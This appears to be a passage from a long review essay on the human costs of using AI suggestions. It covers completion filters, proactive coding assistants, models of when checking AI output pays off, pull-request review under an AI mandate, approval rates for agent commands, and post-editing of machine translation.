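A test on old records cannot show how people behave once they see fewer suggestions. They might read each one more carefully, or wish they still had the ones they used to skim for ideas. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) tested filters on users of the code editors made by their employer, JetBrains. Some users had the filter and others did not.

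The filter raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language, but the share of code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%. With only 157 to 278 users per language, that fall could have been due to chance. A larger test, with about 3,500 users, added a second model that blocks requests before the system generates a completion. Acceptance rose by 2.7%, and the share of code from completions fell by 2.4%, a statistically significant fall. The acceptance rate can therefore rise even when users get less help.

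Cursor, a code editor built around AI, trains the completion model itself to stay silent. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes the method on the company's blog. RL is reinforcement learning, and *online* means that the training data comes from people using the current version of the product. In a simplified version of the scheme, the model receives a reward of 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when it shows nothing. With a chance of acceptance *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

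0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the best policy is to show a suggestion only above that level. This policy is Horvitz's rule with a gain three times the loss. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Each training step requires choices made by the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before the next step. Jain says that one cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours and that there are over 400 million requests a day.

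Cursor reports that its new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore probably accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) while seeing a fifth fewer. If so, Cursor avoided the loss that JetBrains found. But in its post, Cursor doesn't give the underlying acceptance rates or describe how it compared the models. It also doesn't report whether the accepted suggestions were as long as before, or whether programmers finished their work sooner.

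### Assistants that speak up unasked

A chat assistant can also offer help without being asked, and researchers call such an assistant *proactive*. Its messages usually take longer to read than a grey line of code. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had 18 programmers each complete three Python tasks with three versions of an assistant. One version mostly waited for requests. The other two also offered help unprompted, and one of these had a visible cursor that showed where it was working.

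The proactive versions stepped in 398 times. The programmers engaged with 53.3% of these interventions, ignored 34.7% and found 12.1% disruptive. On a seven-point scale of disruption, they gave 1.6 to the version that waited, 4.6 to the proactive version without a cursor and 3.8 to the one with a cursor. Many felt more efficient with proactive help, but task times did not differ significantly.

The best time to show a suggestion was after the programmer had done something definite, such as changing several lines or running the program. Showing one when the programmer had stopped typing worked badly, because people who stopped were often thinking hard. The researchers had intended this trigger to identify moments of low mental effort.

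People may not prefer a helpful assistant if it makes suggestions too often. In *Need Help?* (2024), 65 students spent 20 minutes with an ordinary chatbot and 20 with one of three proactive assistants. They passed 12% to 18% more of the test cases with the proactive assistants. Among students who used one of the two assistants that waited at least 20 seconds between suggestions, 80% to 90% preferred it to the chatbot. The third assistant waited 5 seconds and showed more suggestions at a time. Only 47% of its users preferred it, although they also passed more tests with it. The proactive assistants could see the students' code and the chatbot could not, so some of the improvement may have come from better information rather than from unprompted suggestions.

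*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 professional developers through five days of normal work in a JetBrains editor. The assistant offered advice on code quality at three points, making 229 offers in total.

| When the assistant spoke up | Offers | Opened | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the developer committed code, which saves a finished piece of work | 155 | 52% | Not stated |
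| After the developer gave the AI an unclear instruction | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer rejected an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

Kuo and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, since a developer who has just committed code is ready to review it. But the offers also differed in content. A developer who has just rejected the AI's work has good reason to doubt its next idea, whenever it comes, and one participant said these offers felt "like advertisement". To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to make the same offer at different times.

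Developers also responded to suggestions faster when the assistant started the conversation (45 seconds on average) than when they asked for help (101 seconds). This is weak evidence that unrequested help is easier to understand, because it more often came as ready-made changes rather than example code that the developer had to adapt. Only 27% of participants called the suggestions reliable. For privacy reasons the researchers did not collect the code, so they could not check whether the advice improved it.

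Outside programming, *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) describes a two-step decision. Certain events prompt the system to check whether help might be useful, and narrower conditions then determine whether it offers any. The two-stage code filter similarly checks for reasons to withhold a suggestion before generating one.

### Accepted does not mean correct

All these filters learn from what people accept, which is easy to count. The easiest way to raise the acceptance rate is to suggest less at a time. If each line of a five-line completion has an independent 90% chance of being right, all five lines will be right only 59% of the time, compared with 90% for the first line alone. A filter that ranks suggestions by their chance of acceptance will rank the single line higher, even if the full completion would save much more work.

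Mozannar and colleagues tested for this bias with 164 programming problems. They cut off each correct solution at every possible length and used an acceptance model to rank the versions. When the model was given one or more lines of the solution, its top-ranked version ended within the first fifth of the remaining text in more than 60 problems, and in at least 40 it was only the first token, a word or part of one. The model was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may have been short, so the experiment does not prove that every such model has this bias. But GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a similar problem in the product, where a heavy focus on acceptance could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the accepted characters that programmers keep.

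Filtering also makes some mistakes hard to detect. If a filter hides a useful suggestion, nobody can accept it, so the records don't show that it would have been useful. De Moor and colleagues therefore had to switch off existing filters to collect fair training data for new ones.

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that developers who had accepted more suggestions in the past tended to accept more of the new ones. A personalised filter may therefore show the most suggestions to people who accept readily, some of whom may do so because they check very little.

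The most serious problem is a wrong suggestion that looks right. The programmer accepts it, the system records a success, and the bug appears later. Suppose a correct accepted completion saves 4 seconds but a wrong one adds 60 seconds of debugging. If 5% of accepted completions are wrong, the average acceptance saves only 0.8 seconds (0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 60), and the threshold for showing a completion rises from one third to about 71%. If 10% are wrong, the average acceptance loses 2.4 seconds, and the editor should not show these completions, however often people accept them.

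## Checking a suggestion and what it costs

A programmer can catch a wrong completion before it does damage, but only by also checking completions that turn out to be right. Checking may mean rereading a line, running a test, looking up a source or asking a colleague. It always takes some time or thought and doesn't catch every error, so accepting a suggestion unchecked is sometimes the sensible choice.

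A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows when. Let *p* be the chance that a suggestion is wrong, *d* the chance that checking catches the error, *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *c* the cost of checking. Checking saves *p* × *d* × *L* on average, so it pays when:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and an error that gets through takes an hour to repair. If 5% of suggestions are wrong, a check saves 2.4 minutes on average (0.05 × 0.8 × 60), slightly more than the time it takes. If a better model gets only 3% wrong, a check saves 1.44 minutes and is no longer worth making. Checking breaks even at an error rate of about 4.2%.

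| Per 100 suggestions | Errors that get through | Minutes spent checking | Minutes lost to errors | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% wrong, user checks all | 1 | 200 | 60 | 260 |
| 5% wrong, user checks none | 5 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 3% wrong, user checks all | 0.6 | 200 | 36 | 236 |
| 3% wrong, user checks none | 3 | 0 | 180 | 180 |

A more accurate model can therefore make it reasonable to stop checking while errors remain. In this example, a user who switches to the better model and stops checking saves 80 minutes, but three errors get through instead of one. That is fine if the user bears the whole loss. If each error also takes an hour of a customer's time, the full loss per error is 120 minutes, and checking is worthwhile even at a 3% error rate (0.03 × 0.8 × 120 = 2.88 minutes saved per suggestion), but a user who counts only their own hour will still skip it.

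Checking only the doubtful suggestions can also be better than checking all or none. Suppose the 3% is an average, and the user can pick out a fifth of the suggestions as doubtful. Suggestions in that fifth are wrong 11% of the time, and the rest are wrong 1% of the time. Checking just the doubtful fifth takes 40 minutes and reduces the total from 180 minutes to about 114. This depends on the user being able to recognise which suggestions are doubtful. Someone who cannot read the language of a translation has a *d* close to zero, so checking it on their own is never worth the time.

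The model assumes that the user knows *p*. In practice, people have to estimate it from experience, and those who stop checking no longer learn how often the system is wrong.

### The maze experiments

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) explained overreliance by proposing that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right, perhaps without being aware of it. They tested this in five studies with 731 online participants. Many other researchers have attributed overreliance to cognitive biases or misplaced trust.

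Each participant saw a maze with four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one of them. The suggestion was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path through the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake. Participants learned whether they were right during training but not during the test.

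The researchers varied how hard it was to check a suggestion by using mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares, and by showing the path either as a highlighted line or as a list of directions ("left, up, right"). In one study they also varied the reward for a correct answer.

| What changed | Expected effect | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze instead of small, no path shown | Checking costs more | Rose |
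| Highlighted path added to a small maze | Little change, since the maze is easy anyway | No clear change |
| Highlighted path added to a medium maze | Checking costs less | No clear change |
| Highlighted path added to a large maze | Checking costs much less | Fell |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions, medium and large mazes | Checking costs less | Fell |
| 50 cents per correct large maze instead of 1 cent | Errors cost more | Fell |

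Most of these results match the predictions, but in the medium maze the researchers expected the highlighted path to help and found no clear effect. They suggest the maze was still too easy. Written directions were no better than showing no path, presumably because following 50 written steps with a finger is about as tedious as solving the maze.

In a smaller exploratory study, the highlighted line turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made the mistake obvious. The 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong suggestion. In another study, participants chose between earning 100 credits with the suggestion alone and earning fewer credits with the path as well. They gave up about 17 more credits for the path in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one. People were therefore willing to give up some money for easier checking,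 although 100 credits were worth 10 cents at most.

A participant could accept a wrong suggestion without checking it, or check it and miss the error. A larger maze makes both more likely, so we can't tell from the results on maze size how much of the rise came from people deciding not to check. The effect of the bonus is better evidence of a choice, because extra money doesn't make a maze easier. Participants must have been able to make more effort than they did without it.

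The studies support the idea that people respond to *c* and *L*, but they did not test whether people check less as *p* falls, because the AI's accuracy stayed at 80% throughout. They also used an explanation that always exposed the error, which few real explanations do. Vasconcelos and colleagues doubt that the results carry over directly to medicine, law, or tasks with no single right answer.

### How much time programmers spend checking

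*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) provides an early measurement of the time people spend checking suggestions in real work. The study's 21 programmers, mentioned earlier, solved a short task with GitHub Copilot, then labelled their activity from a recording of the session.

The programmers spent 22.4% of their time thinking about or verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity. Writing new code took 14%. In an average session of about 12 minutes, they spent nearly three minutes checking suggestions and less than two writing new code. Work related to Copilot, which also included editing suggestions, waiting for them and writing prompts to get better ones, took up 51.5% of the session.

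Programmers often accepted a suggestion first and checked it later. An unaccepted suggestion appears in plain grey, while accepted code gets the editor's usual colours, which make it easier to read. Copilot also sometimes suggested a function one line at a time, and a programmer cannot judge a line that calls another function until that function exists.

Checking is hard to time because programmers sometimes accept a suggestion intending to check it later. For these suggestions, the average time between seeing and accepting was 3.25 seconds, or 15.21 seconds when Mozannar and colleagues included the later checking. The programmers went on to edit 53% of them, compared with 18% of the suggestions they had verified before accepting. A log that ends at acceptance would therefore leave out most of the checking and record many suggestions as successes before the programmer had decided whether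 to keep them.

The study is now mainly of historical interest. It used the August 2022 version of Copilot, and 11 of the 21 programmers had never tried Copilot before. It had no comparison group working without Copilot, so it cannot show whether the checking was worth it, although 17 of the programmers thought they had finished faster.

Controlled trials have measured how AI affects the total time a task takes, and their results vary widely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which developers completed isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI. It contrasts these with a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower. Checking and correcting can take more time than the AI saves, but the overall figure doesn't show whether this caused the slowdown.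 The METR trial also used tools from early 2025, which are now well behind the best available.

A finding by He and colleagues may explain part of the disagreement. Developers at the company they studied gained much less from AI in old repositories, the shared stores of a program's code, than in new ones. Large, old programs have more hidden connections that a suggestion can break. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, so the age of the code may not be the reason.

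### When code arrives faster than people can review it

On most software teams, programmers propose changes to a shared program through a *pull request*, which colleagues can comment on before the change becomes part of the program. This adds a second check, by someone who did not write the code or ask an AI for it.

He and colleagues studied what happened to this check at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

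The company met its target of doubling pull requests, with active developers opening 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise may have had causes other than AI. When the researchers compared developers who had taken up AI with colleagues in the same month, their preferred estimate of the gain was a factor of 1.46. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas it would have shrunk if developers had simply split their work to meet the target.

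Review did not keep up. The number of pull requests in the whole company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Scaled to every 100 pull requests in early 2025, these percentages give roughly the following numbers:

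| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People therefore reviewed more code in total than before, but the amount that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, as before the mandate, and handled most of the extra work by approving more pull requests without comment. Automated AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end, up from about 19%.

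In the checking model, this happens when *c* rises. When a reviewer has a long queue, each careful review takes time away from other reviews or from their own programming. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to approval than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month.

The fall in review had no obvious effect on quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the reviews that disappeared had caught few serious errors, or automated reviewers caught those errors instead. But some defects go unnoticed for months, and He and colleagues warn that their measures miss outages and code that has become harder to maintain. An approval without comment is also ambiguous, because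 the reviewer may have read the change carefully and found nothing wrong.

The company is an unusually favourable case because it has generous budgets and many new repositories. Evidence from public projects on GitHub, the main code-sharing site, is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with large AI projects. Another person formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without visible AI involvement. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with AI involvement, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. A few very active contributors may therefore account for much of it.

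Other samples look worse. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its GitHub dataset received no review. AI agents did much of the reviewing that took place, and people often instructed an agent rather than assessing the code themselves. *On Autopilot?* (2026) also found that most pull requests made by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these pull requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than even core members did. This is surprising, since an outsider is less likely to know what a change might break.

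Code with no recorded review may still have been checked. Its author may have tested it, and a sole maintainer has nobody else to ask for a review. Reviewing AI-written code may also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no such difference in rounds at their company, although reviewers there left slightly more comments on AI-written changes.

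### Whether people check in practice

Companies that run AI products can see some of this behaviour directly. The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) used a language model to label 9,830 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in January. About 12% produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, program or interactive tool.

In those conversations, users gave more careful instructions. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context.

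One explanation Anthropic considers is that people ask fewer questions about work that looks finished. But users can check a program by running it or a draft by showing it to a colleague, and neither check appears in the chat. A birthday invitation also has fewer facts to check than an answer about a tax rule. The data show where people ask the assistant fewer questions, but not whether they check less overall.

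Anthropic also found that users who refined an answer over several messages were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who did not. It advises users to stay in the conversation and keep pushing. The advice may be good, but the comparison doesn't show that refining an answer makes people more critical, because a longer conversation gives them more chances to question Claude.

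Approval of an agent's actions is easier to study because the product records every decision. Claude Code can ask permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. When Claude presents a plan for a piece of work, users reject it 39% of the time.

The 97% approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because a careful user would also approve nearly all the commands if nearly all were harmless. The comparison with plans is also imprecise, since a user may reject a safe and workable plan as a matter of taste, while few people have preferences about routine commands such as listing the files in a folder.

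A controlled test avoids this problem. The company hired 1,053 professional testers, telling them only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

That decline may occur because tired people find each check harder, which raises *c*, or because 50 harmless requests have led them to expect the next one to be harmless, which lowers their estimate of *p*. Checking less for the second reason would be sensible if dangerous commands are rare enough. Suppose the damage from a dangerous command takes ten hours to repair, and careful reading catches 80% of such commands. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, it is worth spending up to 29 seconds on each request. If one in 10,000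 is, it is worth spending less than 3 seconds, which is about how long it takes to find the button.

The testers also had less to lose than ordinary users because they worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Their *L* was therefore close to zero, and the maze experiments suggest that people check less when errors do them little harm. Anthropic published the result in an announcement that an automated check would replace most permission requests, so it had a commercial reason to present manual approval as weak. Still, 13.6% is so low that even a large correction would leave many dangerous commands undetected.

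Many users no longer approve each action individually. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed the permission requests or told it to stop asking about shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

Use of full automatic approval tends to increase with experience. The Decoder, reporting on an earlier Anthropic study from February 2026, said that new users ran about 20% of sessions this way, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from checking every action to watching for signs of trouble, which takes less effort per action but works only if they notice trouble in time. People who distrust the tool may also have stopped using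 it long before their 750th session, leaving more trusting users in the experienced group.

Users appear much more diligent in surveys. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria about the extra work they do when a system doesn't fit their circumstances. Of those who had received unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified outputs, compared with 80.8% of the others.

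These figures are not comparable with the 13.6%, because a person can truthfully say that they verify AI outputs and still miss a particular dangerous command. The difference between the two groups fits the checking model, since people who expect more errors have more reason to look for them. But checking could also cause the higher expectations, because people who check more will find more errors to report.

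*c* varies between places as well as between tasks. In the survey, Oyemike and colleagues point out that mobile data can be expensive, connections unreliable and local reference sources scarce. A user in Lagos who asks about a Nigerian institution may therefore be more likely to get a wrong answer and find the error harder and more expensive to detect, while a user in London can easily and cheaply check an answer that was probably right.

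### A simulation of checking in groups

People also see what their colleagues do, which might affect how much they check. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) explored this with a computer simulation. In each of 100 rounds, 400 simulated people faced a task and could solve it alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or check it first. They usually chose the option they expected to benefit them most, given what they believed about the AI. They learned whether an answer was right only by checking it, while accepting it unchecked left them with a weaker and overly favourable impression.

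Letting the simulated people learn from each other's results made their opinions more alike but did not increase overreliance on average. Overreliance rose from about 0.3 to 0.51 when Biswas added *social proof*, which made using AI suggestions without checking them more attractive to a person the more their neighbours did it. The paper's measure of overreliance runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to worse errors.

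A simplified version of the mathematics shows how such a group could tip. Let *u* be the share of people who don't check, *s* the strength of social proof, *k* the advantage of being careful, and *θ* how strongly people respond to differences in payoff. The group settles where:

*u* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*θ*(*su* − *k*)))

With *θ* = 10, *s* = 0.6 and *k* = 0.3, there are two stable solutions, one where about 7% of people skip the check and one where about 93% do. A group in which few people skip the check will stay that way, and so will one in which nearly everybody does, even though the people and the AI are identical in both. If social proof is weaker (*θs* below 4), there is only one solution and the group's starting point doesn't matter.

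Because its members differed in skill and trust, the full simulation changed more smoothly and did not get stuck in two separate states like this. Making other people's checking visible, or weakening the influence of their unchecked use, brought overreliance back down.

These results come from a simulation in which Biswas assumed that people are more likely to skip the check when they see others skip it, so they aren't evidence about real people. Biswas presents them as hypotheses for experiments. Researchers could, for example, show some teams how often their colleagues check AI output and hide this from other teams, then plant errors and count how many each team catches.

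## Correcting a suggestion and what it costs

A person who finds a mistake in a suggestion can throw the suggestion away or repair it. Repairing it seems like less work because part of it is already done, but the person first has to decide which parts to keep. Most measurements of this effort come from translation, where people have corrected machine drafts since the late 1950s.

### Time, typing and thought

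Koponen (2016) surveyed this research in *Is machine translation post-editing worth the effort?* Researchers commonly divide effort into three kinds, following the translation scholar Krings. *Temporal effort* is the time a correction takes. *Technical effort* is the work of inserting, deleting and moving words. *Cognitive effort* is the thought needed to notice an error and plan the repair. Time is the easiest to see, but it includes both typing and thinking, so two corrections that each take a minute can involve very different amounts of each.

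*The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (Green, Heer and Manning, 2013) includes an example that shows the difference. An English sentence about schizophrenia mentioned "loss of train of thought". Google Translate used the French word *train*, which normally means a railway train. French speakers instead talk about losing the thread (*fil*) of their thoughts. Google Translate also made the subject singular, but the translator wanted a plural.

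| Machine draft | Corrected version | Fewest character changes |
|---|---|---|
| Celui-ci | Ceux-ci | 2 |
| peut | peuvent | 3 |
| d'un | du | 2 |
| train | fil | 4 |

The usual measure of technical effort is HTER, the Human-targeted Translation Edit Rate. It is the number of words the translator added, deleted, replaced or moved, divided by the number of words in the corrected version. The corrected fragment has 11 words, including seven that stayed the same, so its HTER is 4/11, or 36%. The *Levenshtein distance* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, which is 11 here.

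Both measures compare only the first and last versions. A translator who deletes *train* and types *fil* presses eight keys, although the edit distance between the words is four. A keystroke log records all eight, along with any changes the translator tried and then undid. But it doesn't show how hard the translator had to think. Making the subject plural changed two words but took one decision, while correcting *train* meant recognising an English idiom and remembering the French one.

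Researchers have several ways to estimate how much thinking a correction takes, none of them very good. They can ask translators to think aloud, but Krings found that this slowed them down by nearly a third. They can look for pauses in the key log or track where the translator's eyes rest, but it is hard to match a pause to a particular problem. They can also ask translators to rate the effort. People use such scales differently, but Koponen cites a study in which sentences rated easy were usually quicker to edit.

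The number of edits is a poor measure of how long a correction takes. Koponen found that sentences that took little time to correct tended to need changes to word endings or simple replacements, while slow ones tended to need a new word order or a fix to a mistranslated idiom. *Improving CAT Tools in the Translation Workflow* (2019) also reports cases where many edits took little time and others where a few edits took a long time. The time depended partly on the translator.

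Koponen notes that clients often pay for post-editing by the hour or on a scale based on how closely the draft matches the text they need. On such a scale, a translator who thinks for five minutes and then changes one word earns little for that time.

Correcting a draft also takes more effort when the finished text has to meet a higher standard. Industry guidelines distinguish a "good enough" translation, which conveys the right meaning but may be clumsy, from one fit for publication. A draft that needs no changes for an internal memo may need an hour's work for a brochure.

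### Post-editing compared with translating from scratch

An invented example shows when a draft saves time. Suppose a translator needs 60 seconds to translate a sentence alone and 15 seconds to read a machine draft. A good draft then takes 10 seconds to correct, while a bad one is useless and the translator has to start again. If *q* is the share of good drafts, the average time per sentence is:

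15 + 10*q* + 60(1 − *q*) = 75 − 50*q*

Post-editing saves time only if *q*, the share of good drafts, is above 30%. A sentence takes 35 seconds when *q* is 80% and 25 seconds when every draft is good, including 15 seconds of reading.

Studies of post-editing have had mixed results, as we would expect from this arithmetic. Koponen describes a 2010 study at the software company Autodesk, in which 12 professionals translated 74% more words per hour by post-editing than by translating from scratch, or about 43% less time per word. Two other studies found no significant gain, but one tested trainee translators and the other tested people who had never post-edited. Machine translation also worked much better for some languages than others. At the European Commission, translators working from French into Spanish could reuse most machine-translated segments, while those working from English into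 Finnish or Estonian found machine translation of little use.

In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) had over 30 professionals correct English–Czech translations from several modern systems. Better systems led to fewer changes, but not reliably to less editing time. A system's score on BLEU, a standard automatic measure of translation quality, did not reliably predict editing time or the quality of the final text. This may be because translators spend most of their time reading when most drafts are already good, and a slightly better system can't save much of that time.

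Green and colleagues tested speed and quality. They hired 48 professional translators, 16 each for Arabic, French and German, to translate 27 English sentences from Wikipedia. Each translator worked alone on some of the sentences, chosen at random, and started the others from a Google Translate draft. The researchers then asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to compare every pair of translations of the same sentence. Each sentence had 16 translations per language, which made 120 pairs, and each pair received three judgements.

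In all three languages, post-editing was faster and raters ranked its results higher, although the evidence on quality was weaker for German. This contradicts Lin's general claim that post-editing makes translations worse. The study is stronger evidence than the two anecdotes she relied on, because the same translators used both methods and the researchers controlled for differences between people and sentences.

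The experiment is a weaker test of her complaint that edited texts still read like machine output, because the raters judged isolated sentences next to a reference translation, which probably rewarded accuracy more than style. Koponen describes an earlier study in which post-edited sentences scored higher for accuracy and slightly higher for clarity, but lower for style. When the evaluators had to choose a favourite, they mostly chose the version translated without a machine.

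Lin also wrote that translators hate post-editing, but in Green and colleagues' survey, 69% of translators called it the faster method. The machine drafts were useful to 56%, and only 15% said they were not. The researchers had not told the translators where the drafts came from. One translator said they were far better than Google's, and that starting from scratch was usually quicker than correcting Google's translations. Some of the dislike may therefore have come from experience with older systems.

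### Interactive translation

Green and colleagues' 2013 experiment did not include interactive translation, the mixed-initiative method that Lin preferred. Their 2015 article, *Natural Language Translation at the Intersection of AI and HCI* (human-computer interaction), reviews the method's history, most of which is discouraging.

In the 1970s, researchers at Brigham Young University built a system that relied on input from a person while it analysed and translated a text. A 250-word document took about 30 minutes of interaction, roughly as long as a human translator needed for a first draft. Later systems did better, but according to Green and colleagues, none improved on the speed or quality of ordinary post-editing. Philipp Koehn's 2009 comparison, one of the more careful ones, had ten students translate with three kinds of interactive help, with post-editing and with no help. Every form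 of help made the students faster and better on average, but the interactive kinds had no advantage over post-editing.

One possible reason is that translators have more to read. They read a fixed draft once and then correct its errors, but when the software rewrites the rest of the sentence after each correction, they also have to check the new words, including any that replaced a correct phrase.

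In 2014, Green and colleagues built Predictive Translation Memory, which starts with a complete draft, as in post-editing, and generates new suggestions as the translator edits. They report that, in a study with professional translators, it became the first interactive system to produce better translations than post-editing, but they don't report any gain in speed. Green co-founded Lilt, the company where Lin later worked, so he had a commercial interest in the method. Because the system starts with a full draft, its success does not show that translators do better when they write the opening words themselves.

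*Synslator* (2023) provides some evidence of faster work with a later system. In a three-week trial, ten experienced Chinese–English translators worked on information-technology texts. One group did ordinary post-editing, and the other used a tool that updated its suggestions as they typed. Across 213,976 words, the group using this tool was 13% more efficient. But the groups had different people in them, and with only ten translators in total, one or two unusually fast ones could produce a gap of that size.

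Other tools help the translator find errors in the draft without changing it. *IntelliCAT* (2021) marks words that are probably wrong, offers replacements and copies formatting from the original. In a test with nine people, it reduced completion time by 52.9% compared with translating from scratch in Microsoft Word. Some of that saving came from the formatting, which translators in the other conditions had to restore by hand.

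Studies with language models are still small. *TRANSLATIONCORRECT* (Wasti, Hung and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to highlight and explain likely errors in machine translations. Twelve annotators, working in six languages, each marked errors in eight sentences, using each of four methods on two sentences.

| Average rating (lower is better) | Spreadsheet | New interface, no highlighting | New interface with GPT-4o |
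|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 4.10 | 4.17 | 2.67 |
| Frustration | 3.50 | 1.83 | 1.75 |

Almost all the drop in frustration came from replacing the spreadsheet, while mental demand dropped only when the tool highlighted likely errors. These ratings are only a first impression, since they are based on two sentences per method. Wasti and colleagues conclude that their tool makes translators more efficient, but they report workload ratings rather than times. People may also find the work easier because they have stopped looking for errors the tool didn't highlight.

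### When the machine corrects the person

A person can also translate first and have a machine suggest corrections. Lin, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Automatic Correction of Human Translations* at Lilt, where a senior translator normally reviews each finished translation. They collected 35,261 English–German sentences translated for three Lilt customers. Reviewers had changed 29% of the sentences for the sportswear company ASICS and 8% of those for the cloud-computing company DigitalOcean.

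The translators' mistakes differed from those in machine translations. An awkward or unnatural phrase appeared in 74% of a comparison sample of machine-translated sentences, but in at most 22% of the faulty human translations. The translators more often made typing and grammar mistakes, left out part of the original or ignored a customer's preferred terms. They had worked with machine help, using Lilt's interactive software.

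Lin and colleagues trained a model to propose corrections, given the English original and the German translation. They first trained it on millions of sentences in which they had randomly inserted, deleted, swapped and repeated letters and words, and then on the reviewers' real corrections.

They judged the model by *precision* (*P*), the share of its edits that matched the reviewer's, and *recall* (*R*), the share of the reviewer's edits that it found. They combined the two in a score that gives more weight to precision:

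F₀.₅ = 1.25*PR* / (0.25*P* + *R*)

On the ASICS sentences, 57.4% of the model's edits were right (precision) and it found 9.4% of the needed edits (recall), for a score of 28.4%. A model that translated the English again found 31.4% of the needed edits, but only 3.3% of its edits were right, so it scored 4.0%. The formula gives precision more weight than recall, based on the judgement that a wrong suggestion makes more work for a reviewer than a missing one.

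Nine professional translators then acted as reviewers. None had worked on ASICS texts before, though they could read earlier examples. Each reviewed 74 sentences, and the model had a suggestion for 57 of them. The researchers randomly chose which half of the sentences each reviewer would see with suggestions. When a suggestion appeared, the reviewer had to accept or decline it before making any other change.

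The reviewers accepted 79% of the suggestions they saw. The table gives medians for the sentences that had a suggestion, scaled to a sentence of 100 characters.

| | Review time per character | Time for 100 characters | Characters typed or deleted | Distance from original to final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion hidden | 361 ms | 36 s | 6.3 | 3.5 |
| Suggestion shown | 367 ms | 37 s | 0 | 1.9 |
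| Shown and accepted | 328 ms | 33 s | 0 | 1.8 |
| Shown and declined | 841 ms | 84 s | 6.3 | 4.3 |

Showing the suggestions significantly reduced typing (technical effort) but made no significant difference to the time taken (temporal effort). In at least half of the reviews that showed a suggestion, the reviewer typed nothing. The differences in the last column were not statistically significant. Lin and colleagues did not measure cognitive effort separately.

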